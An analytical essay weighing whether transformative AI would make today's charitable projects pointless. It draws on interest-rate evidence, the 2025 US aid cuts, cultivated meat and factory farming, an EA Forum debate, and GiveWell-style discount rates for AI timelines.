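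Programmers now have much better tools, so the first result may no longer hold. Neither result measures what firms produce and sell. If a programmer writes twice as much code but the company sells the same software to the same customers, the economy gains little. Output can rise if the company uses the time saved to make something else that people want.

### Spending on data centres

Companies could spend heavily on AI before it made the rest of the economy more productive. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. Much of this pays for data centres, which count as investment in the national accounts when companies build them, whether or not the AI they run ever helps anyone do more work.

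The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so an extra $380 billion could directly add at most about 1.3 percentage points to growth in 2026. The actual addition would be smaller, because companies import many of the chips and servers and build some of the data centres abroad. If spending then levelled off, staying at $760 billion in 2027, it would add nothing to growth that year. To grow by 30%, the economy would have to produce an extra $9 trillion in a single year.

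The national productivity figure combines data-centre construction with any gains that AI brings to hospitals, shops and law firms, so a strong year could come partly from the construction, with little improvement elsewhere.

Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from their spending. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and their model implies high expected growth with a lot of uncertainty. But a company can expect large profits for itself without expecting explosive economic growth. It may also be spending out of fear that a competitor will take its customers.

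### What explosive growth would do to interest rates

Bond prices reflect the expectations of many more investors. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would be very high. People have little reason to save now if they expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within ten years. If they save less and try to borrow more, lenders can charge higher rates.

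The simplest version of their model is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for reasons other than growth, including the chance that they won't be alive. 1/σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and is the same as η in the welfare calculations. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

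Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth in two ways. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. In professional forecasts for 89 countries, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with real rates 0.2 to 1 point higher, or about half a point on average. At half a point, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points.

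That calculation goes far beyond the paper's data, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The paper is also a preliminary draft and does not yet include the promised evidence from patents that higher expected growth causes higher rates.

Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so Chow and colleagues use evidence about individual risks of death. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They invested less in a future they might not see. However, a risk shared by everyone could affect behaviour differently.

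### How likely investors would have to think it

A real rate of 31% depends on everyone being certain of explosive growth. Rates would rise much less if investors merely thought it possible. Suppose a bond will make a single payment in thirty years, and there is a 10% chance that by then its owners will be dead or so rich that the payment is worth nothing to them. Investors would pay about 10% less for the bond today, which would add less than 0.4 percentage points to its annual return over the thirty years.

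The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities, starting from a real rate of 2%. Each column assumes that extinction or extreme wealth comes before the bond pays out.

| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Rise in ten-year rate, in percentage points | Rise in thirty-year rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 26.4 | 8.1 |

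If the theory is right, ordinary interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't think such an outcome is likely within ten years, but much weaker evidence that they think it's impossible. If all investors agreed with AI Impacts' latest median estimate of a 10% risk, and expected nothing else unusual, their belief would be hard to detect in bond prices.

### Real rates in 2026

American real interest rates rose in 2026. The ten-year real rate averaged 2.04% in May and 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since late February came from real rates, not expected inflation.

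The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) lists a thirty-year real rate of 2.58% for December 2025. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. These rates are high for recent decades, but the ten-year rate was higher, at 4.41%, in January 2000.

The ten-year rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year. If AI caused the whole increase, the calculation behind the table implies that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme wealth within ten years by about nine percentage points. But the rise could have more ordinary causes. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and that markets expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate in December.

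AI companies could also push rates up by borrowing to build data centres. Halperin makes this point in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. He calls the interest-rate test "a simple gut check". He thinks it counts against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but that expected growth of 5% would be hard to detect this way.

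Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote one who raised an estimate of the long-run policy rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which could allow lower rates. If AI made prices fall, the real rate quoted on American inflation-linked bonds could be misleading, because those bonds always repay at least their original value.

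### Why rates might not rise

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it. Other economists have since suggested that rates could stay low even if investors expect transformative AI.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. In basic theory, yields should have risen if the releases had raised expected growth or fear of extinction. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to expect general AI sooner.

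Thirty releases in three years is a small sample, and plenty of other news also moved bond prices. But Andrews and Farboodi used statistical tests suited to small samples, and the pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases. In their simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Either effect would be a strange response to news of faster AI progress, so they also consider other models.

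In one of these, AI makes the economy grow faster but most households don't share the gains. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%. The interest rate on safe bonds still falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could move wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) has rates rising as households race to build wealth before AI arrives, so whether rates rise or fall depends on the details of the model.

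New kinds of goods could also keep interest rates low. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps producing new things worth buying, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich people become, leaving them no reason to save less. The same could happen if people cared only about having more than their neighbours, because growth that made everyone richer would leave them no more satisfied. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates.

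These explanations make explosive growth compatible with low interest rates, but they create problems for the growth version of the reset claim. If rates stay low because owners of capital get most of the gains, the new wealth may not reach the people present projects help. If rates stay low because extra money still benefits people who are already rich, a cash gift made today doesn't become negligible when its recipient gets rich.

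Uncertainty would cause fewer problems for the growth version. People who can't tell whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more as a precaution, even if they expect large gains on average. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty explained their results, but uncertainty could still affect the general level of interest rates. Alternatively, investors could be wrong about AI.

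### Who has received the gains so far

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American workers' output per hour rose by 2.1%, while their hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. These figures show that wages can lag behind output, but not that AI was responsible.

Over a longer period, growth has reached many poor countries. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) covers 133 low- and middle-income countries. Between 2001 and 2021, their average income per person rose from about $6,000 to $13,400 after inflation, and the death rate of children under five fell by about half. This is evidence for the second premise. However, national averages can hide people who gained nothing, and growth driven by AI might create less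 work for people in poor countries.

Useful technology can take a long time to reach everyone. In the same data, an average of 46% of people in these countries had adequate sanitation in 2001, and 77% did twenty years later. The share with piped water rose from 77% to 90%. Cities in rich countries were already building modern sewers and water mains in the nineteenth century. AI software can spread much faster than pipes, since a nurse with a phone may be able to use it immediately, but if it diagnoses malaria, someone still has to supply the drugs.

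In his Mercatus interview, Halperin said the theoretical ideal would be to tax those who gain from AI and redistribute the money worldwide. He was surprised by how little work there was on designing such a policy, and he did not have a clear picture of how to carry it out.

### The aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States stopped paying for many treatments that already existed and worked. On 20 January, President Trump suspended most foreign aid. In March the government announced it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, which had supplied HIV treatment, malaria control and food. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate that a year's disruption to malaria supplies would cause nearly 15 million more cases and 107,000 more deaths.

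The United States could easily have afforded to continue its development aid. In 2023 it gave 0.24% of national income, ranking 25th among 30 major donor countries, while Norway gave 1.09%. Other rich countries also announced aid cuts, including 40% in Britain and 37% in France.

Cavalcanti and colleagues estimate that the American cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. To reach this figure, they first compared death rates at different levels of USAID funding from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for income, health spending, sanitation and other differences. Countries receiving at least $7.10 per person each year had death rates 15% lower than those receiving less than $1.97. Death rates were 65% lower for HIV/AIDS and 51% lower for malaria. To check that these results didn't just reflect some other advantage of the countries that got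 more aid, they also compared deaths from injuries and found no significant difference.

They then simulated one future in which funding stays at its 2023 level and another in which it falls by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026 to 2030. The second has about 1.8 million more deaths in 2025 and 2.4 to 2.5 million more in each later year. The uncertainty interval for total additional deaths is 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

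That interval doesn't include every reason to doubt the estimate. The forecast assumes that:

- aid caused the lower death rates it was associated with
- withdrawing aid raises deaths by as much as supplying it had reduced them
- neither other donors nor local governments replace the lost money
- American funding does not return before 2030

Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prove the first assumption or identify which programmes saved lives. A rough check suggests that their estimate may be too high. They credit USAID with preventing about 92 million deaths in 21 years. At average spending of around $30 billion a year, that is about $7,000 per death prevented. Charity evaluators give broadly similar figures for some of the best malaria programmes, but USAID also spent a lot on schools, government reform and other work not mainly intended to save lives.

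Other estimates are lower, though they don't all measure the same thing. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites a study of 93 countries that predicted 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if total aid, not only USAID funding, fell by 11% a year. Another estimate, cited by Cavalcanti and colleagues, is that ending USAID funding would cause almost a million deaths a year. Even at that rate, several million people would die by 2030 for lack of help that rich countries know how to provide and can afford.

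Explosive growth would make such help even cheaper. If American income rose tenfold, the 2023 aid budget would be 0.024% of it instead of 0.24%, and a few generous billionaires could pay for it if the government would not. USAID managed about $35 billion in 2024, less than a tenth of what the five technology companies spent on capital projects the following year. So the second premise could come true even if most rich people had no interest in the poor. But a health programme can't count on this, because somebody would still have to choose to pay, and several of the largest donors cut their aid in 2025.

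## A case in dispute: whether a good AI outcome would end factory farming

Nearly everyone wants malaria to end, yet several rich countries have cut the programmes that fight it. Factory farming is a harder test of the claim that AI will solve existing problems, because most people buy its products and a large industry profits from selling them.

People who expect AI to end factory farming usually have cultivated meat in mind. Companies make it by taking a small sample of cells from an animal and growing them in steel tanks called bioreactors, so nobody has to raise and kill animals for their meat. For AI to close the farms this way, five things have to happen:

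1. AI makes cultivated meat possible at a low price, in all the forms people like to eat.
2. Companies build enough factories to replace the farms.
3. Governments let them sell it.
4. Most people switch.
5. Nobody keeps farming animals for other reasons.

Even if AI solved every scientific problem in the first step, farms might stay open because of one of the other steps. The fifth step concerns animals kept in intensive farms for fur, pet food, laboratory research and medical materials, and a cheap cultivated steak would not end those uses.

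### From 56% to 11%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80% chance that someone will develop cultivated meat and, if so, a 70% chance that it will displace factory farms, for a combined chance of 56%. A reply on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, accepts the 80% if transformative AI arrives but calls the 70% too optimistic. It gives a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or another method that doesn't use living animals, will supply most of the world's meat, which lowers the combined chance to 32%. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and the reply calls its own "very vibesy".

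Cultivated meat could also supply most of the meat people eat without ending factory farming. If people ate twice as much meat as they do now and half of it was cultivated, farms would still raise about as many animals as today.

The reply mainly argues that by the time AI and robots can make cultivated meat cheaply, they will also be able to run chicken sheds cheaply. A millionaire who could eat meat from animals for $10 a year or cultivated meat for $10.25 would ignore the difference and choose whichever they liked better. By Bentham's Bulldog's own account, only 13% of consumers would prefer cultivated meat if it were available today.

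That 13% is weak evidence about what people will want after a transition, because hardly anyone has tasted cultivated meat. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities points out in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (2026) that only a handful of products are on sale. One reader doubted that shoppers would avoid a product that looked and tasted exactly like their usual meat and cost 25 cents less. But labelling rules could stop it from looking the same. The EU recently barred sellers of plant-based and cultivated products from using words such as "chicken", "beef" and "bacon".

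Cultivated meat may also have a bigger cost advantage for some animals than for others. Animals use feed to grow bones, move and think, and a tank of cells avoids much of that waste. By one forum calculation, a chicken turns about a third of the protein in its feed into protein that people eat, so cultivated chicken might eventually cost as little as a third of the price of ordinary chicken. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, so cultivated shrimp would avoid much less waste than cultivated beef. Cultivated meat could therefore take over the beef market but hardly reduce the number of farmed animals, since farms kill far more shrimp than cattle.

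McKay divides the problem into more steps. As an illustration, she supposes a 95% chance that AGI solves the science, 85% that manufacturing becomes affordable, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 11%. She stresses that these numbers are not her forecast.

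Most of the difference between 11% and 56% comes from the two steps about government. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome regulators and farm lobbies could remove both steps from McKay's calculation, leaving three numbers that give 57%. So people can agree about the science and consumer behavior and still disagree about whether AI will end factory farming.

The reader who doubted that shoppers would avoid identical meat also objected to multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because governments can pass bans, repeal them and pass them again until the law settles. A ban with a 40% chance of being lifted in any given decade has a 78% chance of being gone within thirty years if nobody brings it back. On this view, political opposition mainly causes delay. That would support the reset claim in the long run, but better conditions on farms would still matter during the delay.

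### Which problems AI can solve

Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities suggest judging whether AI is likely to solve a problem partly by counting the kinds of obstacle in the way, which may be scientific, economic, political or cultural. A project that has to overcome all four is less likely to succeed through AI alone than one that needs only a discovery, especially if overcoming one obstacle does little to help with the others. They also suggest considering whether AI is good at removing each obstacle, and whether it will help the project's opponents as much as its supporters.

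Researchers can use AI to design new malaria drugs, and no industry is using AI to make the parasite more resistant. Factory farming is different because meat companies can use AI to make their farms more profitable and to advertise their products.

In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) give the evidence needed to apply the test. They reviewed the research, interviewed five experts and judged how much AI would help with each obstacle over about five years, assuming transformative AI does not arrive in that time.

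| Obstacle | Is AI already helping? | Could it help within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing cells and the liquid that feeds them | Partly | Yes |
| Making the science work in large tanks | Partly | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partly | Partly |
| Building cheaper factories | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Getting regulators' approval | Partly | Partly |
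| Political bans | No | Probably not |
| Consumers' attitudes | No | Unclear |
| Raising money | No | Unclear, probably not |

AI helps most with the science, though even there companies use it much less than they could. The main reason is a shortage of data, because each company keeps its cell lines and recipes secret. A far more capable AI might run its own experiments and not need the companies' data.

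Building the factories would be an enormous task. McKay cites an estimate that making 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would require 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity. At the same productivity, replacing all meat would require roughly 3,700 to 15,000 times that capacity. AI would probably raise productivity, and one reader of Clatterbuck's article thought a very rich economy could build the plants in parallel within a couple of years of having a good design. Her team agreed that capacity was not the main obstacle and said they were more worried about social and legal barriers.

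People in the industry worry about legal barriers too. At a conference in 2026, most panellists chose fast approval from regulators over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a huge fall in the cost of the nutrient liquid. Companies can use AI to write better applications, but most of the delay comes from the regulators, who may still want a human to sign off on whether a food is safe. Several American states, along with Italy and Hungary, have banned or restricted cultivated meat, mostly under pressure from farm lobbies. McKay sees no obvious way for AGI to reverse this directly, and thinks a more successful product might provoke more opposition.

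Opponents may also gain as much from AI as supporters do. Moulange and McAuliffe note that conventional producers can use the same tools and have more data, money and equipment, so they can't say whether better AI would speed up displacement or slow it down. But a reader of McKay's post cites Bruce Friedrich's argument in *Meat* that large meat companies might welcome cultivated meat, because it could eventually cost them less, they could patent it, bird flu would not interrupt supplies, and they have relatively little money tied up in farms. If Friedrich is right, the main opponents would be farmers, who have much less money to spend on AI than the big companies but often have a lot of political influence.

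The table describes the next five years, so it does little to refute someone who expects superintelligence in ten. But it is evidence against expecting cheap cultivated meat to close the farms before AI has also transformed government and culture.

### Cheaper meat from the same animals

AI might make conditions on farms worse in the meantime. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard whether he was just trying to make conditions more tolerable until AI solved the problem, Bollard replied that people might use better technology to farm animals even more intensively. He added that an excellent substitute for meat would still face cultural and political barriers.

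Bollard's older newsletter *What could AI mean for animals?* gives examples. Some farm systems use AI to help the animals, such as by listening for chickens' distress calls or prompting a sow to move when she is about to crush a piglet. But he found many more that raise output. A Microsoft system helped a shrimp producer produce 50% more per acre, presumably by crowding the shrimp more closely. The meat industry was quick to adopt antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, but most companies have been unwilling to pay for technology that spares animals pain.

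Growth could make decent conditions for hens easy to afford, but Bollard points out that people could already afford to end factory farming many times over and choose not to. He is more hopeful about AI's effect on the alternatives in the long run, because an animal's body limits how efficient a farm can become, while AI could design food from separate cells that tastes better than anything that evolved.

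Seth Ariel Green, a researcher who works on ending factory farming, doubts that AI will get that far in his lifetime. He compares it to nuclear power, which supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity after about seventy years because a few accidents frightened people into restricting it. He expects AI to kill dozens or hundreds of people in accidents or terrorist attacks, and Western governments to respond by tightly restricting it. The comparison isn't very close, because a government can see a reactor being built and stop it, while anyone with a copy of a program can run it in another country. But if he is right, campaigners will still have to persuade officials, restaurants and shoppers one at a time.

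Green also argues that even if he is wrong about AI, and everyone will be dead or eating free cultivated meat by 2035, factory farming is so terrible that ending it a day sooner is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the reset claim can still agree with this.

AI could also make campaigning more valuable. A contributor to a debate on the EA Forum in March 2026 gave at least a 20% chance that transformative AI would produce a workable plan for cultivated meat within fifteen years. They thought this wouldn't end factory farming by itself, but might make each dollar spent on ending it two to ten times as effective. If there is a 20% chance of such a gain and money is otherwise equally useful later, a dollar saved for that time is worth 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as one spent now. This calculation leaves out the chance that by then money will be useless or humans will no longer be in charge.

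### A future with nobody to feed

Many people who work on AI think this discussion assumes too ordinary a future. West and Lizka expect animals to eventually stop being economically useful, as oxen did when farmers bought tractors and messenger pigeons did after the telegraph. They think animals are more likely to survive in a transformed world because people are attached to them than because anyone needs them for food.

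West told another forum user that people in AI safety were generally resigned to biological humans disappearing after transformative AI, even in the best scenarios. He later said he had put this badly and had meant that humans would no longer be the main force in world events. When another AI safety worker doubted that biological humans would disappear completely, West conceded the point and said most people he talked to probably expected some humans to carry on much as the Amish do today, without being a major force.

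One participant illustrated the economic argument with a company that wants to mine Venus. It could make the planet habitable for human miners and their livestock, or send robots that tolerate the heat, think faster and never eat. It would obviously send robots, so Venus would have no factory farms. But the participant added that some American ports have to pay dockers even though machines now do their work, and a rule like that might force mining companies to send people. West and Lizka worry about similar laws for farming. The US Department of Agriculture already buys surplus farm products, and a law requiring such purchases, enforced by AI, could keep farms running even if nobody ate what they produced.

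Michael Dickens thinks only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, perhaps because people decide to stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. He finds it implausible that AI would outperform people at everything while farm lobbies still ran the state legislatures. McKay replied that institutions and tastes might change slowly, at least for a while. For example, people might insist that humans keep making the final decisions, or they might want traditional food however rich they became. She accepts that most of her conclusions would fail if superintelligence soon followed AGI.

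These positions are easier to compare if we separate the chance of an ordinary future, in which humans still eat much as they do now, from the chance that factory farming would end in one. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a future too strange for farming, and accepts the 32% estimate that factory farming would end in an ordinary future. The overall chance that it survives is then 34%, or 22% using the 56% estimate. One animal advocate says people outside the field share "something like" 99% certainty that transformative AI will end factory farming, and attributes that figure to a writer named Matt Reardon. Someone that certain who accepts the 32% estimate would have to give an ordinary future less than a 1.5% chance.

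Being unable to imagine how factory farms could survive doesn't justify being 99% sure that they won't. Dickens argues persuasively that analysts shouldn't change the technology and assume everything else stays the same. But if the future is too strange to predict, it is also hard to be so sure that it won't include animal farming, which people have done for thousands of years and many would want to keep. Even if factory farms have a one-in-three chance of surviving, today's reforms might not survive with them.

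### The debate of March 2026

The EA Forum debated a broader version of the question from 23 to 29 March 2026. The first draft of the debate statement, in *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, was that "by default" a world where AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings. A later version, in *Announcing*, was that AGI that went well for humans would "probably" go well for animals, with "probably" defined as 70%. The final statement dropped "probably" and read "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (Tremlett 2026, *AGI & Animals*).

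Users voted by placing themselves on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement. During the week, one participant saw slightly more votes for disagreement than agreement. Another noticed clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree".

The scale makes these results hard to interpret, because a position near the middle could mean a 50% probability or a weak opinion. The statement can also be read in two ways. Peter Wildeford, one of the participants, distinguished two questions. The first is whether the methods that make AI safe for people would also make it good for animals. The second is what the world would probably look like if things had gone well for people by any means. He was pessimistic about the first and somewhat more hopeful about the second, because such a world would probably be rich and technologically advanced. The benevolent version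 of the reset claim depends on the second question.

Those who disagreed mostly argued from history. Technology has made people far better off over the past two centuries, but it has also enabled factory farms that confine billions of animals. Many also feared that developers would permanently build today's values into AI, including most people's indifference to farm animals. Those who agreed expected abundance to make factory farming pointless, or thought that a truly intelligent system would recognise that animal suffering matters. The last argument assumes that intelligent systems would converge on the same moral views.

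According to a summary that a participant made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, Simon Eckerström Liedholm of the Wild Animal Initiative put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 30%, if things went well for humans. Aidan Kankyoku put it at about 70% but still wanted people to work on how AI treats animals, since a 30% chance of failure is large when so much is at stake. He cited Claude as a sign that such work can succeed, because newer versions scored much better on a test of harm to animals after Anthropic added animal welfare to the written principles it uses to train the model. That change may not have been the only cause, and a good test score doesn't show how a model would behave when running a supply chain.

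Jim Buhler voted for 0% agreement. He was confident that we shouldn't believe AGI would go well for animals, but he was equally unwilling to believe that it would go badly, so his vote did not express pessimism. He thinks that many considerations could each reverse the answer, that we have surely missed some, and that our judgement in weighing the rest is probably no better than chance. He concludes that nobody should assume either answer when choosing which causes to support. *Best of*, the Forum's selection of the week's posts, calls his contribution a practised example of balancing arguments so that they move the reader in neither direction.

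If Buhler is right, a donor can't dismiss an animal charity on the grounds that good AI will do its work. But the donor can't count on the charity's effects lasting past the transition either, so the case for it depends on what it achieves before then. His claim about chance is more convincing for animals in general than for farmed hens, because with hens people can at least list the steps that would close the farms and look for evidence on each. But another participant noted that human extinction would also end factory farming, so a donor can't credit AI safety work with ending it in futures where people survive.

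The vote reflects the views of an unusual group of people. Forum users chose the topic in an earlier poll and then decided whether to vote. In a previous debate on the site, 564 users voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals than for global health. Their average was 0.70 on a scale where 1 meant full agreement. Few groups of donors or AI researchers would be likely to give that answer.

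Opinions also seem to depend on what people work on. The animal advocate who mentioned the 99% figure had found that most colleagues in animal welfare saw a serious risk that factory farms would survive, while people elsewhere in the movement assumed they would disappear. The advocate suggested that people in animal welfare might want to believe their work still matters and might have thought too little about very strange futures. People outside the field might be overconfident about those futures and have less experience of how firmly shoppers reject meat substitutes.

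### Wild animals

Most animals are wild, and cheap cultivated meat would not cure their diseases or stop them starving. Estimates put the number of wild invertebrates in the quintillions, though nobody knows how many of them can suffer. If cultivated meat allowed farmland to return to forest or grassland, there might be more wild animals, and whether that would be good depends on what their lives are like.

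No one today knows how to help wild animals on a large scale. A superintelligence might learn how, but its makers would have to want it to interfere with nature, and many people who care about wild places would rather leave them alone. If settlers took forests and rivers to other planets for their beauty, or for air and food, they could take parasites and famine there too.

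## Cost-effectiveness estimates that already discount for AI

Charities have to choose projects without knowing whether AI will close factory farms or cure malaria. Some charities, and some of their advisers and critics, have tried to account for that uncertainty in cost-effectiveness estimates. One method is to reduce a benefit by a further percentage for each year before it arrives. Another is to reduce all of a project's benefits by a single percentage, regardless of when they arrive.

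### GiveWell's 4%

GiveWell discounts later gains in income by 4% a year, so a gain due in ten years counts for about 68% of the same gain now. In a rough internal note, GiveWell (2020) reached this rate by adding three numbers:

- 1.7 points because people will be richer in future, so a given percentage rise in income will do less for them
- 0.9 points because an early gain brings others, such as less stress and better nutrition, that build up over time
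- 1.4 points because something unforeseen might stop the benefit from arriving

James Snowden, the main researcher, chose the 1.4 points by judgement. The note's examples of unforeseen events are catastrophe, political instability and major changes in the structure of the economy. Transformative AI could cause all of these, although it does not appear in the note. At a rate of 1.4% alone, a benefit due in ten years keeps 87% of its value, and one due in thirty years keeps 66%. A second researcher, Caitlin McGugan, preferred an overall rate of 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

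GiveWell counts both the deaths its top charities prevent and the extra income that healthier children earn as adults. In a later forum reply, it said that the 4% rate applies to the income. The 2020 note did not discount prevented deaths. By 2023, GiveWell was discounting health benefits only for unforeseen events, according to Kudymowa and Hu's review for Rethink Priorities. The choice of rate therefore matters most for deworming, which GiveWell values largely for children's later earnings.

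### Two proposals to raise the rate

In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022), Delaney argued that 1.4 points was too low for anyone who took AI researchers' forecasts seriously. He started with researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, eighteen years away. If the chance of arrival, x, is the same every year, then (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, and x is 3.8%. The same calculation gives 1.9% for the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which had a median date of 2059.

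Cotra's figure is 2.4 points above GiveWell's 1.4. Delaney assumed that much of the 1.4 was for other dangers, so he rounded the difference up to 3 points, which gave an overall rate of 7%. He used 5% to represent the AI Impacts date. The estimated value of GiveWell's deworming charities would fall by 45–46% at a rate of 7% and by 19% at 5%.

Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a charity research group, proposed a smaller rise, to 4.8%, in an entry to GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. He replaced the 1.4 points with 2.3, made up of 1 point for pandemics, 0.5 for nuclear weapons, 0.5 for other conflicts, 0.1 for AI and 0.2 for everything else. He then subtracted 0.1 because uncertainty about a discount rate lowers the effective rate. Joshi made these estimates quickly and warned that more research could change them.

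Most of the effect on deworming comes from the long wait for the earnings gains, which in the model described earlier start eight years after treatment and last forty years. The table gives the value today of one unit a year over that period. This simple calculation gives results close to those Delaney and Joshi got from GiveWell's spreadsheet.

| Yearly discount | Where the rate comes from | Value of the forty units | Change from 4% |
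|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | GiveWell | 15.0 | |
| 4.8% | Joshi | 12.7 | −16% |
| 5% | Delaney, using AI Impacts' date | 12.2 | −19% |
| 7% | Delaney, using Cotra's date | 8.3 | −45% |
| 10% | Joshi's test of a high rate | 5.0 | −67% |

Estimates for other charities change little. Joshi found that at a 10% discount rate, the estimated value of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, fell 14%. The estimate for New Incentives, which pays parents to have their infants vaccinated, rose 9%. It rose because GiveWell measured charities as multiples of the value of giving the same money as cash, and the higher rate reduced the value of cash by 11% but the value of vaccination by only 3%.

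### Why their figures for AI differ so much

Delaney's figure for AI is 38 times Joshi's, mostly because they counted different events. Joshi counted only extinction, taking a 10% risk this century from Ord's *The Precipice* and spreading it over a hundred years. Delaney counted the arrival of transformative AI and treated it as the end of the benefit, whether or not anybody died. If AI had a 3.8% chance of arriving each year and killed everyone in a tenth of cases, the risk of extinction in each year until it arrived would be 0.38%.

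Even a good transition to transformative AI can reduce the value of the extra earnings from deworming, but a child saved by a malaria net would still be alive. Delaney's method is therefore more reasonable for deworming than for malaria nets. It also changes the deworming estimate the most.

Readers told Delaney that he had overstated his case even for earnings. They argued that AI could arrive years before it had much effect on the poorest countries, and that a higher wage would be as useful as ever until then. Delaney replied that he had been imagining a quick collapse or growth of at least 20% a year, and accepted that a slower change would weaken his conclusion.

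AI could also change the 1.7 points, since GiveWell based them on growth of 3% a year. But an analyst who raises both the third number and the growth rate because they expect AI to make everyone rich is counting the same wealth twice.

Kudymowa and Hu recommended a discount rate of 4.3% in 2023. The extra 0.3 points came from faster expected growth and a corrected formula. They left the 1.4 points unchanged, partly because other organisations linked to effective altruism put existential risk anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3% a year. That comparison doesn't address Delaney's argument, because AI could make a deworming programme useless without an existential catastrophe. Kudymowa and Hu had also chosen to spend less time on this part of the rate than on others.

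GiveWell's 4% discount rate can look lower than it really is beside other organisations' rates, such as the 10–12% that Joshi notes the World Bank uses, because GiveWell applies its rate to percentage gains in income. If incomes grow by 3% a year, this is the same as discounting a fixed sum by a little over 7%. Kuruc and colleagues report this point as a significant criticism of the 2023 review. Delaney's 7% would become about 10% on the same basis.

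### Where GiveWell stands in 2026

GiveWell's main page on cost-effectiveness (GiveWell, 2026) gives no discount rate and doesn't mention AI. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) discusses AI as a tool and describes asking it to look for weaknesses in the organisation's work on water chlorination. One suggestion, that floods make water cloudy and so make chlorine less effective, was new to the staff. This use of AI has no bearing on how long a programme's benefits will last.

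According to the page, since May 2026 GiveWell has funded programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good as its benchmark, giving the same money to very poor people. In Joshi's test, a 10% discount rate lowered the rating of one deworming charity, the SCI Foundation, from 13.5 times the value of cash to 4.3, which would fall below the current standard. Delaney's rate would cut the rating by 45%, to about 7.4, so the charity would still qualify if nothing else had changed.

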